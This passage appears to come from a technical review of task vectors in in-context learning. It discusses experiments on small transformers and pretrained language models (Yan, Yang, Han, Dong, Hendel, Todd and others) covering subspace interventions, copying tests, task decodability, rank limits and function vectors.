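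Values can exceed 100% because a $\gamma$ greater than 1 reverses the component instead of just deleting it. In a long sequence from the third die, that component is close to $\theta_3$, and $\gamma = 1.5$ turns it into $-\theta_3/2$. Because the three task means sum to zero, $-\theta_3/2$ is the midpoint between the other two corners. The component now in effect encodes that the third die is impossible and the other two are equally likely, which is worse than having no information.

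The second intervention shows selectivity, because performance on the major tasks barely fell even though nothing in the search favoured directions that spare them. It can't show that the new-task subspace is orthogonal to the task subspace, because the search considered only orthogonal directions. The evidence for orthogonality comes from the unrestricted search.

This selectivity is limited to the middle layers. Suppressing the new-task directions in the first layers of the regression network also hurt performance on the major tasks. Suppressing them in the last layer of the Markov network hurt performance on the major tasks more than on the new ones, probably because that layer already holds the prediction for every kind of task.

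The evidence is also weaker for chains with a longer memory. In eight-state chains of order 3, removing one learned direction raised the loss on new tasks by 0.28, compared with 0.03 at order 1. Yan and colleagues describe this as a separation that grows with order. But an order-3 chain has 512 possible three-state histories, and a sequence of 192 states is too short to estimate what follows each of them. Even before the direction was removed, the network's loss on new chains was close to that of a uniform guess, so there was almost no in-context learning to remove.

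### What the new-task subspace encodes

The researchers next tried to predict the hidden state's coordinates in the new-task subspace from simple statistics of the context. For dice, the current roll was the best predictor in the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. By the last layer, the best predictor was the set of frequencies of the six faces so far, which the counting rule needs, with an $R^2$ of 0.88.

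For Markov chains, the main candidate for what the subspace encodes was how often each state had followed the current one. These frequencies, the current state and the position in the sequence together explained only 1% to 4% of the variance in layers 0 to 2, but 61% in layer 3 and about 80% in the last two layers. At layer 1, suppressing the full subspace cancelled the entire gain on new tasks, but suppressing only the part that these features explained had little effect. It is therefore unknown what the early layers encode in the subspace.

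In the regression network, the subspace contained something closer to a final answer. The product of the current input and ridge regression's estimate of the weights, $x \cdot \hat w$, explained up to 83% of the variance, while $\hat w$ itself explained almost none. The subspace has only two directions, so it could hardly hold the six components of $\hat w$.

### Data per task or capacity

With more minor tasks, the network has more tasks to store and sees fewer examples of each. Either change could explain why it stops retrieving them. In the main text, Yan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data per task drives the shift, rather than model capacity. They add in the appendix that capacity affects where the shift occurs.

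They tested this on Markov chains in two ways. First, they varied the width of the residual stream while the minor tasks kept their 10% share of the data:

| Width | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor tasks at which behaviour switches | 32 | 84 | 147 | 315 | 388 |

A network 16 times as wide thus still switches, but at about 12 times as many tasks. Second, they kept the width at 128 and raised the total share of the minor tasks in proportion to their number, so that each task kept the same amount of data. With 4, 16, 64 and 256 minor tasks, $\rho$ was −1.28, −1.63, −1.45 and −0.56, so the network stayed closer to the memorising predictor throughout.

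Quadrupling the data for each of 256 minor tasks moved $\rho$ from +0.90 to −0.56. This is good evidence that data per task matters, but weaker evidence that the number of tasks doesn't. Giving each of 1,024 tasks the same amount of data would require more than 100% of the training set, so the closest feasible run gave the minor tasks 80% of the data. There $\rho$ was +1.75, well on the generalising side. Each minor task had 0.078% of the data, the same as in the original design with 128 minor tasks, but the original network doesn't switch until about 147. So with the same data per task, the network with 1,024 minor tasks generalised, while the one with 128 was still slightly closer to memorising. The comparison isn't perfect, because the major tasks also had a smaller share of the data in the 80% run, but data per task alone doesn't account for the result.

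Experiments on chains with a longer memory do not settle the question either. After 100,000 steps, networks trained on eight-state chains of orders 1, 2 and 3 switched at about 360, 70 and 10 minor tasks. These chains have 56, 448 and 3,584 free probabilities each, so the minor tasks at the switch contained roughly 20,000, 31,000 and 35,000 free probabilities in total. A storage limit would produce a nearly constant total, but so would a data limit, because the amount of minor-task data was the same in all three cases.

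The same confound affects *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), which increased the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 but kept the total at 1.2 million prompts, so the prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between performance on training tasks and new tasks narrowed, but more tasks and less data for each could both have contributed. A theoretical result for linear attention, described in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), also suggests that the number of tasks could matter. In this theory, the model can generalise rather than having to memorise once the number of tasks exceeds their dimension, because at least that many tasks are needed to span the space of possible tasks.

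### How this fits the two thresholds

In the two-layer network, a race between circuits determines the lower threshold, and the network's capacity probably determines the upper one. The race is compatible with an explanation based on data per task. Gibson and colleagues also divide a fixed amount of data among their chains, so each added chain leaves less for the others. This would explain why adding chains slows memorising but not the induction head, which learns from every chain at once.

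The researchers disagree about capacity, and much of the disagreement comes from how long they train the networks before testing them. Yan and colleagues usually stop after 30,000 steps, whereas Gibson and colleagues train for up to a million and estimate which networks would never return to memorising. Extending the training of the eight-state networks from 30,000 to 100,000 steps more than doubled the number of minor tasks at which they switched. The switching point therefore depends at least partly on the length of training, as does the point at which memorising replaces the induction head.

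*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a similar drift in regression. With 256 or 512 tasks, above the supposed diversity threshold, the transformer kept moving closer to the memorising predictor over 100,000 steps. It also moved closer to the generalising predictor, but more slowly. The paper argues that this refutes the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only move towards the generalising solution.

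This doesn't rule out a final limit on storage. In the two-layer design, a million steps would give each of 7,000 chains about 18,000 sequences. The deeper network switches when each minor chain has about 2,600 sequences. So a shortage of data on that scale can't easily explain the upper threshold, although the networks differ too much in size for an exact comparison.

The designs also differ in how common each task is. In the two-layer experiments, all chains are equally common, so the circuits compete to predict the same sequences. In the deeper networks, three tasks are so common that storing them always helps, while the minor tasks contribute only a tenth of the loss. One network can then use a retrieval mechanism for the major tasks and another mechanism for the rest. Yan and colleagues did not test for a race by changing how fast one mechanism is learned, so their results neither confirm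 nor rule out a race.

### One pooled vector or two mechanisms

A separate subspace for new tasks can be consistent with the finding that a single pooled vector can support generalisation, because one vector can have components in several subspaces.

Suppose a pooled vector contains two numbers, the average of the stay-or-switch feature and the share of time in state A. The sticky chain settles at (0.8, 0.5) and the flipping chain at (−0.8, 0.5). If these are the major tasks, the task subspace is the first axis. The earlier chain that leaves A with probability 0.06 and B with probability 0.3 settles at (0.8, 0.83). The decoder can distinguish it from the sticky chain only by the second number, which lies in an orthogonal subspace produced by the same average.

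But this simple code doesn't match the intervention results. With this code, the decoder also needs the first number to predict the new chain, so removing the task subspace would ruin predictions for new chains as well as major ones. In the trained Markov network, removing the subspace reduced the in-context gain on new chains by only 13%. The network must therefore hold most of the information it needs for new tasks outside the task subspace, even where that duplicates information inside it. A pooled vector has room for this, since six-state chains have 30 free probabilities and the residual stream has 128 dimensions.

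An induction head working alongside the retrieval mechanism would fit the intervention results equally well. It supplies only how often each state followed the current one. These frequencies amount to five independent numbers, so they fit in the six directions the researchers removed. The researchers also found these frequencies in the last layers, but a decoder that selects one row from a pooled table would leave the same numbers there.

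Probing the early and middle layers could distinguish the two explanations. If the network pools all the pair frequencies, a probe there should recover what followed each state in the sequence, not just the current one.

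## Small transformers trained on input–output examples

In a Markov chain, each state is both evidence about the task and the starting point for the next prediction. Other studies separate these roles by using sequences of example inputs and outputs, $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k$, followed by a query input whose output the network has to predict. The task is the function $f$ that turns inputs into outputs.

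Yan and colleagues used input–output pairs in their regression experiment, but they estimated task vectors by pooling hidden states over many positions and sequences. Other researchers look for a task vector at a single position, such as an output token or an arrow between input and output, and test whether it can replace the examples. Finding a task vector at one position doesn't rule out averaging, because earlier attention layers may have collected information from the whole sequence at that position.

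### Copying the state of one output token

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out when a task vector forms. Their main network has three layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no position encoding. In the main task, $y = w \cdot x$, where $x$ and $w$ have six components and every sequence has a new $w$. A sequence contains up to 63 examples and begins with a special token $z$, whose embedding the network learns. The test for a task vector has three steps:

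1. Run the network on $z$ and $k$ examples, and record the hidden state at the last output token, $y_k$, after some layer.
2. Run the network on just $z$ and a new input, with no examples.
3. Overwrite the state at $z$ after the same layer with the recorded one, and compare the output with the correct answer.

The vector here is the state at a single position. With the best layer, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without any information about the task. Predictions from the full set of examples were somewhat more accurate.

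An error of 0.25 requires fairly detailed information about $w$. The researchers draw $w$ from six Gaussian clouds, each centred on a vector with a single 1 and five zeros. They give the variance of each component as 1/4, but a baseline of 1.2 fits a standard deviation of 1/4. With that standard deviation, a vector that conveyed only which cloud $w$ came from would leave an error of $6/16 \approx 0.38$.

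However, the result of 0.25 depends on using 50 prompts per task, and with one prompt the network performed at chance. According to the appendix, more prompts give "more concentrated" vectors, which suggests that the researchers average the recorded states, although the formula in the main text uses the prompts only to choose the layer. If they average, the vector resembles a task mean $\theta$ more than the pooled vector $\varphi$ of one sequence. The network can infer $w$ from one sequence, since it predicts well from the examples, but it doesn't seem to gather that information at one position in a form that still works when copied.

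One attention head in the second layer suggests how the vector might form. In this head, each output token attends mostly to itself and the previous output token, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a running update of the task information. This pattern reaches back only one example per layer, but determining $w$ takes six examples. The network must therefore also collect information from more examples, through other heads or in the first layer.

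### When the vector forms and where

Yang and colleagues varied the number of components of $w$ from four to nine and the number of layers from three to eight. The vectors were clearest with up to seven components and three to five layers. In the three-layer network, the second layer was usually the best. With six components and five or six layers, copying from any single layer gave results close to chance.

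More examples didn't always help. With five components and four layers, the vector was clearest after about four examples, just before the prediction error levelled off, and then became less useful.

The researchers suspect that larger networks estimate the answer directly from the examples without first storing the task. Two further experiments fit this explanation. Widening the residual stream from 64 to 256 dimensions made the task vectors in regression less clear. Limiting attention to the latest three, five or seven tokens made them clearer and more stable but slightly worsened ordinary predictions, since the network could no longer attend directly to distant examples.

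Width had the opposite effect on a discrete family of tasks, where the wider network had clearer vectors. Each task computes $f(x) = (ax + b) \bmod 1000$, with three possible values each for $a$ and $b$, so there are only nine tasks. Yang and colleagues argue that a shortcut is harder to find when the inputs are tokens with learned embeddings. The small number of tasks may also matter, because the network only has to recognise which of nine rules applies, much as the Markov-chain network does when $K$ is small.

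None of four extraction methods found a task vector when the prompt had a separator token between each input and its output. Hendel and colleagues had found task vectors in large language models at such a token, the arrow. Yang and colleagues suggest that large language models have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means, whereas in a small network the separator is only an extra position for computation.

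### A training loss that creates a task vector

Since ordinary training often left no usable vector at any one position, Yang and colleagues added the copying test to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the network, $\ell$ the prediction error, and $P_i$ a prompt with $i$ examples and the next input. The first term is the usual loss. The second is the loss when the network receives only a new input and $h_i$, the state at the $i$-th output token after a layer chosen in advance. This second term is small only if $h_i$ contains enough information to perform the task.

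In eight-layer networks, copying gave near-chance results after ordinary training. With the added loss, copying worked almost as well as the full set of examples, as long as the chosen layer was not the first. Ordinary predictions stayed about as accurate as before. In the three-layer regression network, five prompts per task were enough to match ordinary predictions once the loss was added.

The effect on unfamiliar prompts varied. Networks trained on the discrete task performed much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. Networks trained on linear functions did slightly better on $y = w \cdot (x \circ x)$, where $x \circ x$ squares each entry of $x$, but were less robust to weights three times as large. Networks trained on $\sin(w \cdot x)$ improved on $\sqrt{w \cdot x}$, but this result is hard to interpret because the function, as written, is not real for half of the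 inputs.

Yang and colleagues also used sequences from hidden Markov models and from random automata (machines that move between states according to the tokens they produce). Here they took each vector from a single prompt. The added loss again improved results on the copying test, and it also improved ordinary predictions, including on prompts with random errors. Compared with the regression results, these are better evidence that one position in one sequence can hold a usable vector.

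The added loss guarantees that a sufficient vector exists, but not that the network relies on it when the examples are present, because the query can still attend to every example in every layer. Blocking the query's attention to the examples after the chosen layer would test whether the network relies on the vector. The researchers mention this blocking as a way to save computation. The second term provides extra training on every example, which may explain some of the gains in robustness.

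### Separation and use of the tasks emerge together

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked how task vectors form during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems whose 16 input components are divided into four sets of four. Only one set affects the output in each sequence. Each sequence has new random weights for the components in that set and contains 20 slightly noisy examples. The task vector encodes only which set the sequence uses.

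Identifying the set makes the problem much easier, because the network then has to estimate only four weights instead of 16. Without noise, any of the four sets can fit four examples perfectly, since each has four adjustable weights. The fifth example is the first that can clearly rule out a wrong set, so a network that tracks the sets can predict well after about five examples.

In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the network's errors at first resembled those of lasso regression over all 16 components. Lasso regression favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Then the hidden states for one set separated from the others at layer 5, and the error for that set fell towards that of a four-component regression. The other three sets separated from each other later, and their errors fell at the same time. Which set separates first seems to be a matter of chance, and in one repeat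 all four improved together.

Han and colleagues tested the connection by replacing a sequence's layer-5 state with the mean state for one of the sets. While three sets still overlapped, swapping their means had little effect on the error, but swapping one of their means with the separated set's mean sharply increased it. At the end of training, the right set's mean reduced the error and any other set's mean increased it.

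The vector in this test is a mean over sequences, inserted at a single position. Because each sequence has different weights, the mean retains the relevant components but not the weights. The network still predicts better with the right mean inserted, so later layers must get the weights from the examples. Hendel and colleagues' two-stage account doesn't describe this network well, since the vector narrows down the problem without replacing the examples.

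Han and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to separate the tasks (encoding) develops together with its ability to apply a different method to each (decoding). A plausible reason, similar to the one for the two parts of an induction head, is that separate states don't help the model until later layers treat them differently, which those layers can't do until the states are separate. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it can't establish which change starts first.

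Tasks that share a method may never separate. In another experiment, four sets drew on the first eight components and four on the other eight. The two groups separated as the error fell, but the overlapping sets within each group stayed mixed. The paper's evidence on entirely different kinds of function is unclear because the main text reports strongly overlapping states for a mixture of linear, sparse, leaky ReLU and quadratic functions, while the appendix reports clear separation and lists different functions.

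### How well task decodability predicts accuracy

To measure separation, Han and colleagues define task decodability (TD). They collect 100 hidden states per task from the same layer and label each with its task. For each state they find its ten nearest neighbours among all the others and predict the task that is most common among those ten. TD is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(h, z) \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat z(h) = z\big]$$

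Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of states $h$ with their true tasks $z$, $\hat z(h)$ is the majority task among the neighbours of $h$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of the four regression sets is fully separate and the other three are mixed together. The prediction is then correct for every state in the first set and about a third of the states in each of the others, so TD is about 0.5. TD is 0.25 at chance and 1 at full separation.

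The researchers then applied the TD score to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. In one group of tasks, the model had to find the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to apply an unstated logical operation, such as AND, to two five-digit binary numbers. Tasks with higher TD generally had higher accuracy, and the same trend appeared in a larger Llama model and three Gemma-2 models. The researchers plotted the results with fitted lines but didn't report a correlation coefficient, so the evidence supports a positive relationship but doesn't establish how well TD predicts accuracy.

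Han and colleagues also changed the model or the prompt and measured average TD and accuracy again:

| | Word types: TD | Word types: accuracy | Binary: TD | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Further training of first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Further training of last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

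Training the first ten layers raised both TD and accuracy, as the researchers had predicted. Training the last ten raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points but could not change TD, because they measured it at layers 13 and 15 of 32, before the trained layers. Stating the task in the prompt gave the highest TD but only 34.4% accuracy on word types, so a high TD is not enough for good performance.

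The last row may also make the model appear to infer more than it does. For the binary tasks, TD was already high in the earliest layers when the prompt named the operation, so the neighbours may have been close only because they shared the same words.

TD also depends on which tasks the researcher compares. A network may separate the sticky and flipping chains perfectly, but adding a third chain almost identical to the sticky one would lower its TD even if the network stayed the same. Han and colleagues therefore recommend choosing tasks that are easily confused.

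### A task vector as one combined example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the prompt's examples. The paper derives this for linear attention, which uses the dot products of queries and keys directly as weights. The task is $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a square matrix. Each example occupies three positions: the input, an arrow represented by zeros, and the output.

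With the weights restricted to a form that treats inputs, outputs and positions separately, Dong and colleagues identify a solution at which the gradient of the training loss vanishes. In this solution, the first layer brings each input together with its output and also writes a combination of all the examples into each arrow position. Up to constant factors, the combination is

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

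The weights $\beta_i$ depend on the positions of the examples, not on their content, so the vector is a weighted sum over the sequence, stored at one position. A vanishing gradient doesn't prove that training will reach this solution, but the position weights in trained networks had the predicted structure.

Because the task is linear and every $y_i$ equals $W x_i$, the combination also satisfies $y_{\text{tv}} = W x_{\text{tv}}$, which makes it a correct example of the task. In a test with four-dimensional inputs, inserting the vector into a prompt without examples worked about as well as giving the network one ordinary example. But that test used only matrices of the form $W = w_1 w_2^\top$, for which every correct output is a multiple of $w_1$. It also used normalised outputs, so once the direction was known, only the sign was left to predict.

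### Why one example cannot carry a high-rank mapping

For a general matrix, one example is not enough. A single linear-attention layer predicts, up to a constant,

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\, x_{\text{test}}$$

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the matrix in brackets approaches $W$ as the number of examples grows. With only the task vector in the prompt, this matrix becomes $y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$, which has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$. Adding more layers of this kind doesn't remove the limit, because they only form linear combinations of the outputs in the prompt, and $y_{\text{tv}}$ is the only output there.

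For instance, let $a = (1, 0)$ stand for a lower-case letter and $A = (0, 1)$ for its capital, and let the task be to switch between them. The two examples $a \to A$ and $A \to a$ together give

$$A a^\top + a A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which performs the switch correctly. Adding the examples before multiplying gives $x_{\text{tv}} = y_{\text{tv}} = (1, 1)$ and a matrix of four ones. For either letter, the output is then $(1, 1)$, halfway between the two possible answers.

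A linear embedding of Markov pairs loses information in the same way. The rank limit applies to this linear mechanism, not to every task vector formed by averaging. If an earlier layer computed the products $y_i x_i^\top$ before averaging, the pooled vector could hold the whole matrix.

No choice of $\beta$ solves the problem. If a rank-one matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both results are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, which allows only $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

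### The test with two-way tasks

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B. They combined familiar tasks with their inverses, so a prompt might contain both $a \to A$ and $B \to b$. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, followed by accuracy with an inserted task vector.

| Pair | Forward | Reverse | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
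| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Present tense and gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The task vector performed well when the task went in either direction alone but poorly when the task combined them. On the letter task, it usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The exceptions to this poor performance were copying, where the task vector reached an accuracy of 0.98, and finding antonyms, where it reached 0.73, compared with 0.83 when the model was given the examples. Dong and colleagues match copying to $y = x$ and finding antonyms to $y = -x$, the two exceptions in the proof.

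The rank limit is probably not the full explanation for the failure on two-way tasks. A rank-one map sends all inputs to multiples of one vector, so it should be poor at turning 26 letters into 26 different capitals, yet the task vector did this with 91% accuracy. Much of the mapping must therefore come from Llama's own weights. The vector may select a familiar operation, such as capitalisation, and a prompt with both directions may produce a mixture of two selections. This would also explain why copying and finding antonyms are exceptions, since each follows the same rule in both directions.

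A further experiment gives only modest support to the single-example account. If that account is right, several vectors should work better than one, so Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four examples. In Llama-13B with one example, accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 60.4% with a single vector to 61.8%. They attribute the small gain to the model's heavy reliance on the last arrow, the only one that can receive information from the whole prompt.

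The later conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states the conjecture more loosely. It describes the task vector as encoding a single example "distilled from the original ones" and drops "linear combination" from the conjecture's name.

### Why token dropout favours task vectors

In the linear network, the task vectors don't improve ordinary predictions. Dong and colleagues found the same best performance with and without arrow positions, and their result on the optimal weights explains why. Let $X$ and $Y$ have the inputs and outputs as columns, and let $\Lambda$ have the weights for each arrow as a column. If the network treats all the combined examples as extra examples, they contribute

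$$\sum_j (Y\beta_j)(X\beta_j)^\top = Y \Lambda \Lambda^\top X^\top$$

Dong and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network with standard Gaussian inputs, $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix at the optimum. The task vectors then contribute a multiple of $YX^\top$, which the original examples already supply. The multiple can be zero, in which case no task vectors form.

Token dropout, which deletes random tokens during training, makes these copies useful because the combinations at the arrow positions may still contain part of a deleted example's information. Dong and colleagues prove that dropout penalises the fourth powers of the weights, which favours spreading the weight over many examples. When each position can attend only to earlier ones, the best weights decline from recent examples to older ones. Dong and colleagues found a similar decline in a practical language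 model by changing one example at a time and measuring how much the task vector moved.

This doesn't show that dropout causes task vectors to form in language models, which developers often train without it. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb the tokens in a similar way, but their proof covers only dropout.

### Learning how much each attention head contributes

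A weighted sum can also combine attention heads instead of examples. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, construct a separate vector for each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last position, averaged over many prompts for the same task. The researchers keep the transformer fixed and learn only the weights $\omega_{\ell j}$ by gradient descent, whereas function vectors give every selected head the same weight. A regression transformer with 12 layers and eight heads per layer has 96 of these weights.

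Saglam and colleagues tested the method on prompts longer than any in the transformer's training. The transformer's predictions deteriorate on such prompts because it has never learned the later position encodings. Adding the learned vectors returned the error to about its level at the longest training length, for both linear functions and small neural networks. Weights learned on prompts only 25% to 37% longer than those in training also worked on much longer ones. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions. LoRA, a standard method that trained about 196,000 additional parameters, brought no notable improvement.

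The learned vectors also made the distribution of final hidden states closer to the distribution at the longest training length. For linear regression, the KL divergence between the two fell from 1.10 to 0.30, compared with 0.65 for function vectors.

Saglam and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode the task, but the long prompts still contain all the examples. The transformer may therefore still infer the function from the examples, while the added vectors correct the disturbance from the unfamiliar positions. Yang and colleagues' copying test is stricter in this respect because it removes the examples, leaving the vector as the only source of information about the task.

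## Task vectors in large language models

A pretrained language model has too many connections to cut one at a time, so researchers usually patch a vector from one prompt into another and check whether the model performs the first prompt's task. Such tests give strong evidence that large models form task vectors. The evidence on whether pooling produces these vectors is more limited and mostly recent.

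### Moving a hidden state into a prompt without examples

Hendel and colleagues gave a model several examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on the real query alone, such as "Corn →", and replaced the hidden state at its arrow after the same layer with the recorded state. Because the first run used a dummy query, the recorded state can't depend on the real query. Leaving the examples out of the second run prevents later layers from attending to them.

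The experiments covered 18 tasks on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks included translation, grammar, factual knowledge and simple operations on letters and lists, all with one-token answers. The best layer $L$ on separate data was an intermediate one. With the vector inserted, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10–20%.

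In another test, the prompt kept its examples, but they showed a different task from the one the vector encoded. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that later layers rely mainly on the vector, even when they could use the examples.

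### Summing the outputs of selected attention heads

Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task information. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
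3. Average this effect over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is the task's function vector.

They then added the function vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten proper examples.

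| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with mean hidden state added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The mean hidden state did poorly without examples, although Hendel and colleagues had succeeded with a hidden state from a single prompt. This could be because Hendel and colleagues overwrote the old state and searched for the best layer, whereas Todd and colleagues added to the old state at a fixed layer.

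A function vector averages head outputs over prompts rather than positions, so it is closer to a task mean $\theta$ than to the pooled vector $\varphi$. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions of one prompt, but averaging over prompts hides how much each position contributed. The attention patterns give some indication, because the selected heads attend most strongly to the output words of the examples.

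### From the examples to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) later traced how information reaches these heads, using five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, including capitalisation and naming a country's capital. They treated each part of the prompt as a node and attention between two parts as a connection. To cut a connection, they replaced the keys and values that one part received from another with those from a prompt of random words.

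The analysis began with a simple circuit in which each example's output word receives information from its own input word, and the last token before the answer collects information from all the output words and from the query. This resembles the Markov-chain circuit, with input–output pairs in place of pairs of neighbouring states. The simple circuit alone kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals.

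The missing connections ran between examples, mostly from each input word to the next input word and from each output word to the next output word. When the right connections were restored for each task, the circuits reached at least 90% of full accuracy with ten examples. Circuits chosen on the 2B model also reached this level in the 9B and 27B versions. The connections between examples are mainly in the lower half of the network, and the connections that collect the results are mainly in the middle and upper layers.

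Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the connections to the last token carry. Replacing it with information from other valid examples of the same task did not hurt performance, but using mismatched pairs largely destroyed it. The last token thus collects information about the task rather than about particular words.

### How the examples add up

For any attention head, there is an exact formula for what the examples contribute. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the positions into the set $C$ that belongs to the examples and the rest:

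$$u = \sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output, $w$ is the share of attention that falls outside the examples, and $u'$ is what the head would output if it gave no attention to the examples. The vector $b$ is the examples' contribution. If the attention weights within $C$ are equal, $b$ is proportional to the plain mean of the examples' value vectors.

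The formula follows from the definition of attention, so it isn't evidence of a task vector. The empirical question is whether each example makes its own contribution to the task information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this with function vectors from single prompts, which avoids averaging over prompts. They computed the vector $v_{\text{FV}}$ for the full prompt, then a vector $v_i$ for each example by allowing the last token to attend only to that example and the query. Finally they fitted

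$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

With three to ten examples, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$ was at least 0.875. The cosine alone is weak evidence, because function vectors are often similar to each other. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.90 between function vectors from prompts of the same general format in Llama 3.1 70B. The fitted vectors also recovered most of the actual vectors' accuracy gain when inserted into prompts without examples, which is more convincing evidence.

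This is the closest known parallel in a language model to the pooling step. On ordinary tasks the attention weights are also fairly even. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of attention over the examples as a share of its maximum and found values above 0.95. With ten examples, the effective number of examples is then at least $10^{0.95} \approx 8.9$. The heads therefore compute close to a plain average over examples, but not over all tokens, because they give more weight to the output words.

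The weights become uneven when some examples are ambiguous. For instance, "cut → cut" fits both the past tense and plain copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. In one test with past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 61% of the attention on examples in the normal model, and 32% when the researchers blocked attention between examples.

This weighting differs from the Markov-chain circuit, and the difference is useful because an ambiguous example adds nothing to the log-odds between two candidate tasks but still takes up a share of a plain average. Raising the unambiguous share from 32% to 61% therefore almost doubles the useful evidence in the sum. The weighting also differs from that of an induction head, which weights positions by how well they match the current state. In most of the ambiguous tasks (capitalisation was the exception),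 the preference for particular examples depended more on the other examples than on the query.

Interactions between examples could improve the function vector by changing either how much attention each example receives or what its value vectors contain. Wang and colleagues switched each effect on and off separately. Changing the attention usually helped more, and more consistently, while changing the value vectors sometimes made the function vector worse.

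*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces each head's attention with its average pattern over a large body of text. Prompts that require more in-context computation tend to deviate further from this average. A head that always spread its attention evenly would not deviate from it.

### Task subspaces in twelve models

Yan and colleagues looked for the geometry of their small networks in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, with 20 examples per prompt. For each task, they averaged the hidden state at the colon after the query. They then measured how much of the hidden state in new prompts lay in the subspace spanned by these task means.

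In 11 models, this share peaked in the middle layers at an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.67. For unnatural variants of the tasks, such as "run" → "runrun" or answers spelled backwards, it was at most 0.12. The mixture weights also identified the task. Picking the largest of five weights was about as accurate as chance after one example, at least 97% accurate after four, and always correct after 20.

Gemma-3-4B was the exception. Its share was 0.70 for ordinary tasks and 0.41 for unnatural ones. Even ordinary prose with no task reached 0.38, because this model's hidden states have a large component in common whatever the input. Its weights still identified the right task every time after 20 examples, so it differed from the other models more in how well it separated unfamiliar tasks than in how well it recognized familiar ones.

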